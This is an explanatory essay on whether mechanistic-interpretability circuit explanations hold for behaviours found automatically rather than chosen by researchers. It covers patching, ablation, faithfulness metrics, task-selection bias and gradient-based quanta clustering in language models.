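# Do circuit explanations hold for behaviours that were found automatically?

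## What a circuit explanation claims and how it is tested

A circuit explanation attributes one behaviour of a neural network to a small set of internal parts and the connections among them. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. Training sets millions or billions of numerical weights, but nobody writes down the procedure those weights carry out, so researchers have to recover it by experiment. Much of this work now concerns language models, which take in text and assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word).

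In this field, a behaviour is a regularity in a model's outputs. When a person defines the regularity in advance, such as adding two numbers, it is a task. The mechanism is the computation the model carries out to produce the output, and a circuit is a hypothesis about that mechanism. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation that can describe the mechanism.

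### The model as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token position, a transformer keeps a running vector of numbers called the residual stream. The vector starts as an encoding of the token itself, and every layer adds to it. Attention heads fetch information from other positions in the text. MLP blocks (small feed-forward networks) transform each position separately. Neither kind of component overwrites the stream, so after layer ℓ its content is a plain sum:

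$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the initial encoding, and the formula leaves out some rescaling steps. At the end, the model converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary item, then turns the logits into probabilities.

Because the residual stream is a sum, each component's input splits into contributions from all the earlier components. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a computation graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output feeds another. Even GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, has 32,491 edges, according to *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024). A circuit keeps perhaps one or two per cent of them.

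How finely to cut the graph is the researcher's decision. Heads and whole MLP blocks are coarse units. An MLP block also contains individual neurons, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to say what it contributes. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are one attempt at a better unit. An SAE is a separate small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions out of a very large dictionary:

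$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

Each direction $v_i$ is a feature, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly it is active (zero for most features), $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon(x)$ is whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) treated both the features and the error terms as nodes of the graph. For subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small language model, fewer than 100 such nodes accounted for most of the performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for half. The comparison somewhat favours the features, since each error node is a whole vector that the SAE left unexplained, and Marks and colleagues call it unfair to compare such nodes with neurons.

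### A behaviour as a dataset and a number

Researchers have to decide where a behaviour begins and ends, because the graph doesn't mark it. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes how they do this. They observe a behaviour in a model, collect prompts that produce it, and choose a metric, which is a number computed from the output that measures how strongly the model shows the behaviour. They do all this before they pick the units of the graph and start removing pieces.

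The most studied example is indirect object identification. A model is given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the task in *Interpretability in the Wild*, choosing it partly because a simple algorithm solves it. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, this difference averaged 3.56 for GPT-2 small, which gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, because other continuations are possible too. A circuit that reproduces the logit difference therefore explains why the model favours Mary over John, but not necessarily why it predicts a name at all.

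Most studies add a contrast prompt, a second input that differs from the first only in the property under study. For the apple sentence, Hanna and colleagues would replace the second "John" with a third name such as "Sally", which leaves Mary and John about equally likely. Replacing it with "Mary" would make "John" the right answer. These are slightly different experiments, and *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, notes that the contrast input largely defines the task.

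### The effect of a single part

Suppose the question is whether one attention head matters for choosing Mary. The direct way to find out is to run the model on the original sentence, overwrite that head's output with the value it takes on the Sally sentence, let everything downstream recompute, and see how the metric moves. The change is the head's indirect effect:

$$IE = m(x \mid do(a = a_{\text{patch}})) - m(x)$$

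Here $m$ is the metric, $x$ the original prompt, $a$ the activation of the part, and $a_{\text{patch}}$ its value on the contrast prompt. The *do* notation comes from causal inference and means that the experimenter sets the value directly. If the logit difference is 3.0 in the original model and 1.8 after the swap, the indirect effect is −1.2, so the head was favouring the right answer. Some heads have a positive effect, which means they were favouring the wrong answer.

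This takes a fresh run of the model for every part, which is slow for thousands of edges and hopeless for hundreds of thousands of features. Attribution patching replaces the experiment with a straight-line estimate from the gradient, that is, from how steeply the metric changes with the activation at its original value:

$$\widehat{IE} = \nabla_a m\,\big|_{a = a_{\text{clean}}} \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

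where $a_{\text{clean}}$ is the activation on the original prompt. Two forward passes and one backward pass yield this attribution score for every part at once.

The estimate fails where the metric is locally flat. Take a toy case in which $m$ equals $a$ up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond that, with $a$ at 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrast prompt. The true effect is −1. The gradient at 3 is zero, so the score is zero, and the part looks irrelevant. The remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over N points on the line between the two values:

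$$\widehat{IE}_{ig} = (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\alpha} \nabla_a m\,\big|_{\alpha a_{\text{clean}} + (1-\alpha)a_{\text{patch}}}$$

where $\alpha$ runs in equal steps between 0 and 1. In the toy case the gradient is 1 over a third of the line and 0 elsewhere, and a third of −3 gives the correct −1. Marks and colleagues used ten steps. Hanna and colleagues, who use five and blend the input encodings of the two prompts rather than the activations, found that the repair matters in practice: on subject-verb agreement, circuits built from the plain gradient score were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges.

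Even an exact indirect effect is measured by changing one part while all the others run normally, so it may not predict well what happens when thousands of parts change together. The scores can be used to pick candidate parts for the circuit, but testing the circuit takes another experiment.

### Removing everything else

To test a circuit, researchers keep its parts running and ablate the rest of the model, which means replacing the activations there with values that carry no information about the behaviour. Researchers disagree about which values to use.

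Zero ablation sets a component's activation to zero. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the component's usual output as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy and used mean ablation instead, which replaces the activation with its average over a reference set of prompts. Mean ablation removes only what varies across the reference set. Every indirect-object sentence contains a repeated name, so an average over such sentences would keep the signal that the circuit is supposed to compute. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names. A third option is to insert the component's value on the matching contrast prompt, as in the definition of the indirect effect. This uses only values that the component really produces, and removes only what distinguishes the two prompts. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed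 in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the choice among these methods affects the results for several published circuits, sometimes by a lot.

Faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that survives the ablation. With $m(M)$ for the metric in the full model, $m(C)$ for the metric when only the circuit runs normally, and $m(\varnothing)$ for the metric when the experimenter has ablated everything (the empty circuit), the usual formula is

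$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

If the full model's logit difference is 3.0, the empty circuit's is 0.5 and the circuit's is 2.5, then faithfulness is (2.5 − 0.5)/(3.0 − 0.5) = 2.0/2.5 = 0.8. Subtracting the empty circuit's logit difference excludes any preference that remains when no part of the circuit is running. Wang and colleagues do not subtract it, so the 87% they report for their circuit of 26 attention heads is the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's.

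Faithfulness scores can fall below 0 or rise above 1, with no fixed limit in either direction. GPT-2 small contains heads that work against the correct name, and a circuit that left them out could reach 3.5 in the example above, for a faithfulness of 1.2. A circuit that kept those heads but left out the helpful ones might reach only 0.2, below the empty circuit, and score −0.12. Real circuits can score even further from 1. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), Hanna and Mueller studied sentences that lead readers towards a wrong parse, and their two circuits for Pythia-70M scored 3.48 and 0.20. They attributed the 3.48 to missing features with negative effects, and the score did move towards 1 as they added more features. Getting close to 1 took many hundreds of features, too many to label by hand. Yet changing the features they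 had labelled reversed the model's preferred reading, while changing random ones did not, so a circuit with a poor faithfulness score can still contain some parts that matter.

Whether 1.2 is better than 1.0 depends on the purpose. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers have used one word for two aims: finding the parts that make a model good at a task, and finding all the parts that affect its performance in either direction. A claim about mechanism requires the second aim, for which the ideal is exactly 1 and any overshoot is an error.

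A circuit can also score well on average because its errors on individual sentences cancel out. Miller and colleagues found that the indirect-object circuit matched the model well on average but badly on many individual sentences, with some scores far above 100% and others below zero.

### Sufficient, necessary, complete

High faithfulness shows that the circuit is sufficient, meaning it preserves the behaviour on its own. To test whether the circuit is also necessary, researchers ablate it, leave the rest of the model intact and check whether the behaviour disappears.

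A circuit can easily pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a model has two identical pathways, either of which can produce the answer. The first pathway alone is perfectly faithful, but it isn't necessary, because the second still produces the answer when the first is ablated. An explanation that mentions only the first pathway therefore misses half of the mechanism. Something close to this happens in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had been idle or doing something else compensated.

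A circuit is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the behaviour. Marks and colleagues test this by computing the faithfulness of everything outside the circuit, which should be near 0. This is in effect the necessity experiment with a normalised score. Wang and colleagues use a stricter test, in which removing any set of parts K from the circuit should do as much damage as removing K from the whole model. Their circuit passed when they chose K at random or removed one class of heads at a time. When they searched for a K that would fail, they found sets for which the two results differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. A smaller version of the circuit, without the backup heads, was about as faithful as the full one, and only the completeness test distinguished the two. They also checked minimality, which requires every part of the circuit to contribute,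 and found that each head made a difference of at least 1%.

### The right parts and the right story

All these tests check whether the named parts cause the behaviour. Circuit papers usually also make a separate claim about what the parts compute. Conmy and colleagues automated the search for edges and left interpretation to a later step, in which a researcher proposes a function for each node and tests it.

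The proposed explanation of the indirect-object circuit is that the model finds the names, discards any that appear twice, and outputs the one that remains. Wang and colleagues supported this with evidence other than a faithfulness score. The heads that are supposed to copy names put the name they read among their top five outputs in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The explanation also predicts that the model should make more mistakes if Mary, the correct answer, also appears twice. Inserting "Mary had a good day" before the final sentence raised the rate at which the model preferred John from 0.7% to 23.4%, while with an extra mention of John the rate was 0.4%. This is decent support for the discarding step, though Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of the trick without the circuit, and they left the MLP blocks out of their analysis.

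An interpretation is a causal claim. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that explaining a system by a computation means making claims about what would happen if the steps went differently. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) concludes that a statement such as "this component implements this step" must be tested by intervention, and adds that several hypotheses may fit the same data.

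Mueller and colleagues run such interventions on arithmetic. If a model adds by carrying the one, some part of it should hold the carry. Replacing that part's value on 17 + 25 with its value on 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry, should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. On Llama-3.1 8B, the best method at the best layer produced the predicted answer in 66% of cases. This does not refute the explanation, because the carry may be somewhere the methods did not search. In the same benchmark, the circuits that the best methods located for arithmetic in this model matched the full model's behaviour almost exactly. So the location was nearly perfect but the interpretation was still in doubt, and anyone who calls a circuit "valid" has to specify whether they mean its location or its interpretation.

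When researchers choose a task themselves, as with the sentences about Mary and John, they already know which contrast prompts to write and what algorithm to look for. An automatically found behaviour is a group of inputs, or of model parts, that an automated method proposes before anyone has named what they share. The question is whether researchers can still locate parts that are sufficient, necessary and complete for such a behaviour, and whether an account of what those parts compute would survive its own causal test.

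## Why researchers choose the tasks they do, and what that may hide

The search for a circuit starts with a behaviour to explain. In most published work, a person chooses that behaviour, and usually has some reason to expect the search to succeed.

In the three-step procedure that Conmy and colleagues describe, researchers choose a behaviour, divide the model into units, and then use patching to remove whatever the behaviour does not need. Most researchers pick a clearly defined behaviour, because its circuit will be easier to interpret than the mixture of circuits behind a vague one. Wang and colleagues were similarly attracted by the simple algorithm behind the sentences about Mary and John. Researchers also study individual tasks because Conmy and colleagues considered it intractable to explain a language model on every input in its training distribution, as others had done for some very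 small models.

The algorithm that Conmy and colleagues introduced, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), automates only the patching. A researcher supplies the graph, the prompts, the contrast prompts and a threshold τ. ACDC starts at the model's output and works backwards. At each component it takes the incoming edges one at a time, replaces what the edge carries with its value on the contrast prompt, and measures how much further the output moves from that of the full model. Write $G$ for the full model, $H$ for what is left of the graph at that moment, and $H_{\text{new}}$ for $H$ without the edge. ACDC deletes the edge for good if

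$$D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}}) - D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

where $D_{KL}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. The search for edges is automatic, but the behaviour still comes from a person.

Researchers repeat the three steps with a slightly different dataset or a different granularity until they are satisfied with the explanation. Someone who gets a messy circuit can narrow the dataset until the circuit looks clean, and they have then defined the behaviour partly by what gave a good result.

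### The selection concern

Circuits may look valid because researchers chose behaviours for which circuits are easy to find. This selection concern has three versions, which need separate answers. First, the chosen tasks may not represent what models do. Second, knowing the answer in advance may shape the explanation. Third, researchers may validate a search method by showing that it recovers circuits people had already found, which is weak evidence that it works elsewhere.

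An example with invented numbers shows how much unrepresentative tasks could inflate the apparent success rate of circuit explanations. Suppose a model has 1,000 behaviours, 100 of which have compact circuits, and researchers publish on 20 behaviours, 18 of which have compact circuits. Circuit explanations then succeed in 90% of published cases but 10% of all cases, even if every paper is correct. A behaviour with a compact circuit is 81 times as likely to reach publication (18 in 100) as one without (2 in 900). A random sample of 20 behaviours would include about two with compact circuits.

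The published record would look the same if 900 of the 1,000 behaviours had compact circuits and researchers had picked without bias. Telling the two cases apart requires sampling behaviours regardless of how easy they look, which is hard because nobody has a list of a model's behaviours to sample from. An algorithm that proposes behaviours could supply one, though any such algorithm will favour some kinds over others.

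### Looking under the streetlight

*Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey by Räuker, Ho and colleagues, made this complaint about interpretability research in general. It calls cherry-picking "harmful and pervasive" and says that many papers present a single, highly successful application of a method, often in a toy model. This flatters current methods and may also affect which methods researchers develop. Some computations are probably easier for humans to understand than others, so a field that rewards success on simple ones will end up with methods poorly suited to the rest. If that is right, the damage is worse than in the invented example, where the methods were fine and only the statistics were misleading. The survey recommends evaluating techniques on randomly or adversarially sampled tasks.

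Stephen Casper, one of its authors, also co-wrote a later review that applied the criticism to circuits. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) calls the problem "streetlight interpretability", after the man who looks for his keys under the streetlight because he can see better there. It says that researchers have deliberately selected tasks that are simple to define and study, citing the indirect-object study, and that this gives a misleading impression of how hard it would be to find a circuit for an arbitrary task. The review is partly self-criticism, since Conmy and Miller also co-wrote it.

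The practice has continued since, sometimes openly. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained so that most of their weights are zero, which makes their circuits smaller. The researchers manually interpreted circuits for three tasks "chosen for their apparent simplicity" and spent roughly one researcher-day on each. At that rate, one person would need about four years to interpret a thousand behaviours, even in models designed to be easy to read, so anyone who interprets circuits by hand has to be selective.

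Sharkey and colleagues also claim that attempts to study arbitrary circuits have gone less well, citing *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023). In that work, a Google DeepMind team tried to reverse-engineer how a language model recalls facts, down to the level of neurons. They looked for a narrow task that involves factual recall and chose naming the sport a given athlete plays. They first used a fairly standard circuit analysis to reduce the problem to five MLP layers from a pretrained model. These layers turn the sum of the tokens in the athlete's name into a representation of the sport. On a filtered set of athletes, the layers gave the right sport 86% of the time.

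The team then tried to work out how the five layers do this. Mathematically, the layers are a lookup table that maps names to sports. The researchers tested hypotheses about how neurons might store such a table and ruled out some simple ones, but judged that they had mostly failed at the ambitious version of their goal.

This is a less direct test of the streetlight criticism than the citation suggests. The team chose the task of matching athletes to their sports, partly because it was narrow, so it isn't an arbitrary behaviour. The relevant difference from the indirect-object task is probably that there is no short algorithm to find. The rule "discard the name that appears twice" covers any number of sentences, but almost nothing in an athlete's name indicates the sport, so a table of such facts may have no summary much shorter than the table itself. The failure was also one of interpretation,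 since the researchers had located the layers responsible but couldn't explain how they worked.

Factual recall has remained difficult to explain. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that it involves several independent and qualitatively different mechanisms, whose contributions add up to the right answer. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) still described the mechanisms behind fact storage as unclear, and took the opposite approach, constructing MLPs that store given facts.

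### Knowing the answer beforehand

A researcher who expects a certain algorithm can unintentionally build that expectation into the experiment, because patching only detects parts of the model that respond to what the researcher chose to vary. Replacing the second "John" with "Sally" removes the repeated name, so patching picks out the parts that respond to repetition. If another part responds to the distance between the first two names, patching will miss it. That distance is the same in both sentences, so the part's activation is much the same in both, and swapping one for the other has little effect.

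*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) makes the much stronger claim that researchers had needed a full description of the algorithm to find every circuit identified by then in a real-world language model. This seems too strong. ACDC needs prompts and contrast prompts but no description of the algorithm, and Conmy and colleagues report that it drew their attention to surprising token positions that help GPT-2 small choose the right gendered pronoun. Researchers also don't always find the algorithm they would have guessed. Sharkey and colleagues mention modular addition (adding as on a clock face), which a person might do with simple carries. A small transformer had learned to do it with a Fourier transform, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

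The risk is greater once researchers start to describe a circuit in words. According to Sharkey and colleagues, researchers guess by intuition what each component does, design a custom experiment to test the guess, and repeat this several times until the description satisfies them. Papers usually present only the final description, so readers can't tell how many others the researchers tried and dropped. With enough attempts, some description is likely to pass a few experiments by luck.

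The task may also be a human category with no counterpart in the model. The indirect-object circuit fits so many individual sentences badly that Sharkey and colleagues suspect that choosing a task and then asking how the model performs it may be the wrong way to reverse engineer a model. They suggest learning the division into tasks instead.

### Testing methods on circuits that people had already found

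To test ACDC, Conmy and colleagues needed correct answers to compare it with, and for ordinary models they had only circuits that people had worked out by hand. They counted how many edges of the published circuit ACDC found and how many it included that were not in that circuit. One test was the greater-than task, where a model reads "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" and should continue with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

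This is an impressive reproduction, but it measures only agreement with earlier researchers. It also gives a misleading advantage, because somebody who already knows the answer can see which settings work. For example, ACDC did poorly with contrast values on two small models whose weights a compiler called Tracr had generated from a written program, but it recovered their circuits perfectly with zero ablation. For a new behaviour, researchers would have no way to know that zero ablation was the better choice.

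The published circuits may also be wrong, in which case a method scores lower for disagreeing with a mistake. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, examined six circuits that researchers had been using as benchmarks. Two are from the Tracr models, whose true circuits are known by construction. The other four are for identifying indirect objects and making greater-than comparisons in GPT-2 small, completing Python documentation (the "docstring" task) in a four-layer model, and induction in a two-layer model. Induction means continuing a repeated sequence the way it continued earlier, so the next token after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" should be "ley".

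Three of Shi and colleagues' tests are deliberately strict. For the equivalence test, they compare the circuit with the full model input by input. If the circuit is as good as the model, each should outperform the other about half the time, and they accepted anything between 40% and 60%. For the independence test, they knock out the circuit and test whether the remaining model's performance is statistically independent of the full model's. If it isn't, some information relevant to the task has survived outside the circuit.

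The minimality test looks for edges that do nothing. The effect of removing an edge $e$ from a circuit $C$ is the average change in the score $s$ over the inputs:

$$\delta(e, C) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,s(C(x), y) - s(C_{-e}(x), y)\,\big|$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer and $C_{-e}$ is the circuit without the edge. Removing even a useless edge will have some effect, so the researchers need a baseline. They add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the newly added edges, record the effect, and repeat this 1,000 or 10,000 times. If removing an edge of the real circuit does not have a clearly larger effect than removing these presumably useless ones, the circuit is not minimal.

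| Circuit | Inputs on which the circuit beats the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr (two circuits) | none: the outputs are identical | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | 3% | fail | pass | pass |
| Indirect object | 24% | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | fail | fail | fail |
| Docstring | 10% | fail | fail | unclear |

The docstring entry is unclear because the paper's main results list the circuit as minimal, but its appendix describes fewer than half of the circuit's edges as significantly different from the random ones.

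The equivalence failures may be less serious than they look. A circuit that fell 1% short of the model on every input would fail the test because it would never beat the model, yet most researchers would be pleased with it. The minimality failures are more of a problem for the benchmarks. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges of the greater-than circuit and about 20% of those in the indirect-object circuit with little effect on faithfulness. A search method that correctly left out those edges would have scored worse against the published circuit.

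The induction circuit did best of the four circuits from trained models, but it was found by ACDC rather than by hand. ACDC used zero ablation to find it, and Shi and colleagues also used zero ablation to test it. Since ACDC deletes edges that make little difference, it's not very surprising that the remaining edges all made a difference.

The circuits did much better when compared with random ones. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the docstring and induction circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. Knocking out any of the four did more damage than knocking out an equal number of random edges from the rest of the model. When the random edges could also come from the circuit itself, the difference remained clear for every circuit except docstring.

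Oddly, in both GPT-2 small tasks, knocking out the circuit did more damage than knocking out the entire model. This happened only when the replacement activations came from contrast prompts, so Shi and colleagues concluded that a circuit can't be judged solely by how much damage its removal does.

The two hand-picked circuits in GPT-2 small give a baseline for automatically found behaviours. They failed every strict test but still clearly beat random circuits. If a circuit for an automatically found behaviour does the same, it is no worse than the examples that made researchers confident in circuit explanations.

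### Who chooses the tasks now

More recent work has widened the range of tasks, but people still choose them. MIB, a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, has four tasks. They chose indirect object identification and arithmetic because researchers had studied them extensively. They also chose two less-studied tasks, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object and a set of school science questions called ARC, because they worried that methods would improve only on a narrow range of tasks.

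ARC is a real step away from choosing tasks that are easy to explain, since nobody would pick it for having a simple algorithm. Mueller and colleagues describe their study as the first causal investigation of how language models answer ARC questions. But the answer is always one of four letters, and some of the contrast prompts change only the letters or the order of the options. A circuit found with those prompts may explain how the model selects a letter but very little about how it answers the science question. Later studies have also tended to stay with the same tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits across six tasks, all of which except Boolean logic have counterparts in MIB.

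In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a single policy to prune the graph of GPT-2 small. The training behaviours were four variants each of indirect objects, greater-than and docstring completion. Khadka then froze the policy and applied it to seven "held-out behaviours", meaning behaviours it had not seen in training, including subject-verb agreement, acronyms and two kinds of syllogism. A person, rather than an automatic method, chose all seven and supplied a metric and contrast prompts for each. Six of them already had published circuits in GPT-2 small. As one check on the results, Khadka counted how many of the published components the policy had recovered, as in the ACDC test.

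The seventh behaviour was recalling the capital of a country, for which there was no published sparse circuit. After a short round of extra training, Khadka's policy had a faithfulness of 0.892 on this behaviour, its lowest score, and between 0.920 and 0.995 on the other six. For comparison, Khadka also ran ACDC on these seven behaviours and the three training tasks. It reached 0.9 on all of them except capitals, where its best result was 0.72. The one behaviour without a published circuit was therefore the hardest, which fits the selection concern. But a single behaviour can't establish a pattern, and circuit methods have a poor record on factual recall anyway.

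Khadka also excluded a behaviour, induction in GPT-2 small, because it needed too many candidate edges. The policy can handle only 3,000, which an attribution score selects beforehand, but the candidate set for induction had to grow to about 16,000, half the graph, before it contained a faithful circuit. To its credit, the paper reports the exclusion. In the invented example, a behaviour from the 900 without a compact circuit would be left out of the published results in much the same way.

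### Simple tasks as model organisms

Researchers who study simple tasks may reasonably reply that a simple task can serve as a model organism, a place to develop methods and find mechanisms that also occur elsewhere. Biologists learned a great deal about heredity from fruit flies, which they chose because the flies are easy to keep and breed, not because they are typical animals. On this view, researchers never meant the success rate among published circuits to estimate anything.

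The reply depends on whether the findings transfer to other tasks, and some do. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) cites studies in which the same components serve different tasks. Induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated sequences, also appear in the indirect-object circuit, so a researcher who had studied only induction would have learned something about that circuit too.

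Whole algorithms transfer less reliably. Researchers worked out a Fourier method that small models use for modular addition, but *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) points to later studies in which small models trained on such tasks learned various qualitatively different algorithms. It adds that a circuit found with one dataset may behave differently on other inputs. If small models trained on the same task can learn different algorithms, a finding in one of them is weak evidence about a large model trained on much broader data.

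GPT-2 small, the field's standard test model, fails at most of the tasks in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, so it has no working mechanism to study for those tasks. It solved 92% of the indirect-object problems, but only 6% of the colour questions, 3% of the science questions and none of the addition problems. Mueller and colleagues also warn that it may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms from larger models trained on more data.

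Induction is perhaps the best available test of the reply, because researchers have looked for its circuit in models of different sizes. Of the four circuits that Shi and colleagues took from trained models, the best was the one for induction in a two-layer model. In GPT-2 small, which is still tiny by current standards, Khadka could not find a faithful induction circuit among 3,000 edges. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the two-layer model has no MLP blocks and the attribution score may have ranked the edges in GPT-2 small badly, making the circuit seem more spread out than it is. Taken at face value, though, they show that the larger model still has induction heads but no compact circuit for induction. That supports using model organisms to form hypotheses about components, but not assuming that an arbitrary behaviour in a larger model will have a small circuit. Researchers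 can test that assumption only on behaviours that nobody picked for being simple.

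## Finding behaviours by grouping text that the model processes alike

A language model makes thousands of predictions on an ordinary document, one for every token. If an algorithm could group these predictions by how the model makes them, each group would be a candidate behaviour that nobody had to think of first. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes such a method, called quanta discovery from gradients.

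They were mainly trying to explain why larger models improve so smoothly. They conjectured that models learn discrete pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta. A quantum might retrieve a fact or carry out an algorithm. Larger models have room for more quanta and learn them roughly in order of how often they are useful, so average error falls smoothly as models grow, even though each quantum is learned abruptly. If this is right, understanding a network means listing its quanta, and researchers could draw behaviours from that list at random.

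### How the method works

A sample is one token together with the text before it. The model's loss on a sample is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For each sample $i$, Michaud and colleagues compute the gradient of this loss:

$$g_i = \nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the context, $y_i$ the next token, and $\theta$ the weights of the model $f_\theta$. The gradient has one entry for each weight, which measures how steeply the loss on this token changes with that weight. Attribution scores also use gradients, but with respect to activations. If a model uses the same internal module for two predictions, the weights in that module should have similar gradients on both, while the gradients of irrelevant weights should be close to zero.

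The next step is to compare every pair of samples by cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way and 0 for gradients at right angles:

$$C_{ij} = \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_j\|}$$

Suppose a model had only three weights, and three samples had the gradients (1, 0.2, 0), (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1, 1). For the first two, the dot product is 0.92 and the lengths are about 1.020 and 0.906, so the cosine is about 0.996. For the first and third, the dot product is 0.02 and the cosine is about 0.02. The first two samples form a group because the loss on both depends mainly on the first weight.

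Michaud and colleagues convert each cosine into an angular similarity between 0 and 1, $1 - \arccos(C_{ij})/\pi$. The two pairs in the example get 0.97 and 0.51, so even samples with almost nothing in common have a similarity of about one half. Finally, they use spectral clustering, which treats the samples as points in a network, with stronger links between more similar samples. It uses eigenvectors of a matrix derived from those links to place strongly linked samples close together, then divides all the samples into a number of groups that the researcher sets in advance.

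Michaud and colleagues applied this method to 10,000 tokens from The Pile, a large collection of text, using the smallest model in the Pythia series. They asked for 400 clusters, averaging 25 tokens each. Many of the clusters, though not all, looked coherent when they inspected them by hand. One consisted of number sequences that the model had to continue, where the correct next number varied. They also tried the method on a model trained on simple stories. One of the resulting clusters contained only the word "time" after "Once upon a", and another contained nouns that the story had mentioned earlier.

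In most of the Pythia clusters, all the samples are predictions of the same token. Michaud and colleagues judge that the samples in such a cluster usually also share a reason for that token. They left out the gradients of the weights that encode and decode tokens, partly because these may reflect the input and output more than the computation in between. But the remaining gradients still depend on the next token, because the error is computed from it. Sorting the samples by their next token would also produce single-token groups, and comparing the clusters with those groups would show how much the gradients add.

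### Which predictions enter the sample

Michaud and colleagues kept only tokens on which the model's loss was below 0.1 nats, meaning it gave the right token a probability above 90%. They reasoned that if a model cannot predict a token, it has no mechanism for doing so, and they suspected that very easy tokens are more likely to depend on a single skill. They also excluded tokens that the model could copy from earlier in the text by induction, because these are very common and the method had trouble grouping them.

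Nobody chose the behaviours, but they come only from tokens that passed the filter, which keeps those with a loss near zero. Such losses are by far the most common in the Pythia models, so the filter does not confine the method to a rare kind of token. However, these tokens contribute little to the average loss. Most of it comes from tokens with a loss of 5 to 10 bits, meaning that the model gave the right answer a probability between 1 in 32 and 1 in 1,000. Finding a valid circuit for every cluster would therefore reveal little about predictions on which the model is unsure. The preference for tokens that depend on one skill also raises a mild form of the selection concern, since such tokens probably have simpler explanations.

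Cluster sizes don't reliably show how common each behaviour is. Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem with 500 known subtasks, each of which involves determining whether a particular set of three bits contains an odd number of ones. Samples from the same subtask had more similar gradients on average. However, the frequency of the subtasks fell with their rank to the power −1.4, while the cluster sizes fell with an exponent of only about −1.1. A subtask ten times further down the list should have been about 25 times rarer, but its cluster size suggested it was only about 13 times rarer. Ordinary text may not divide into subtasks at all, so the distortion could well be worse there.

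### One skill per token

Spectral clustering puts each sample in exactly one group. That makes sense if each prediction depends on a single quantum, an assumption that Michaud and colleagues call "likely unrealistic". Borrowing terms from genetics, they call a prediction monogenic if it depends on one quantum and polygenic if it depends on several. In the example with three weights, a prediction that depended on the skills of both the first and the third sample might have the gradient (1, 0.3, 1). Its cosine similarity is 0.72 with the first sample's gradient and 0.71 with the third's. The algorithm would probably group it with one of them, and the result would not show its connection to the other.

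To see how common monogenic tokens are, Michaud and colleagues followed the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of increasing size. The loss on a monogenic token should drop at the size where the model first learns the relevant quantum. Some tokens showed this pattern, but on most the loss improved at several sizes, which suggests that most are polygenic. This evidence is not decisive, because a sharp drop could be noise from a single training run, and gradual improvement could mean that models don't learn in discrete pieces at all. Michaud and colleagues say that their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete. The method could still find behaviours if that assumption were false, but only if similar gradients indicate similar computation.

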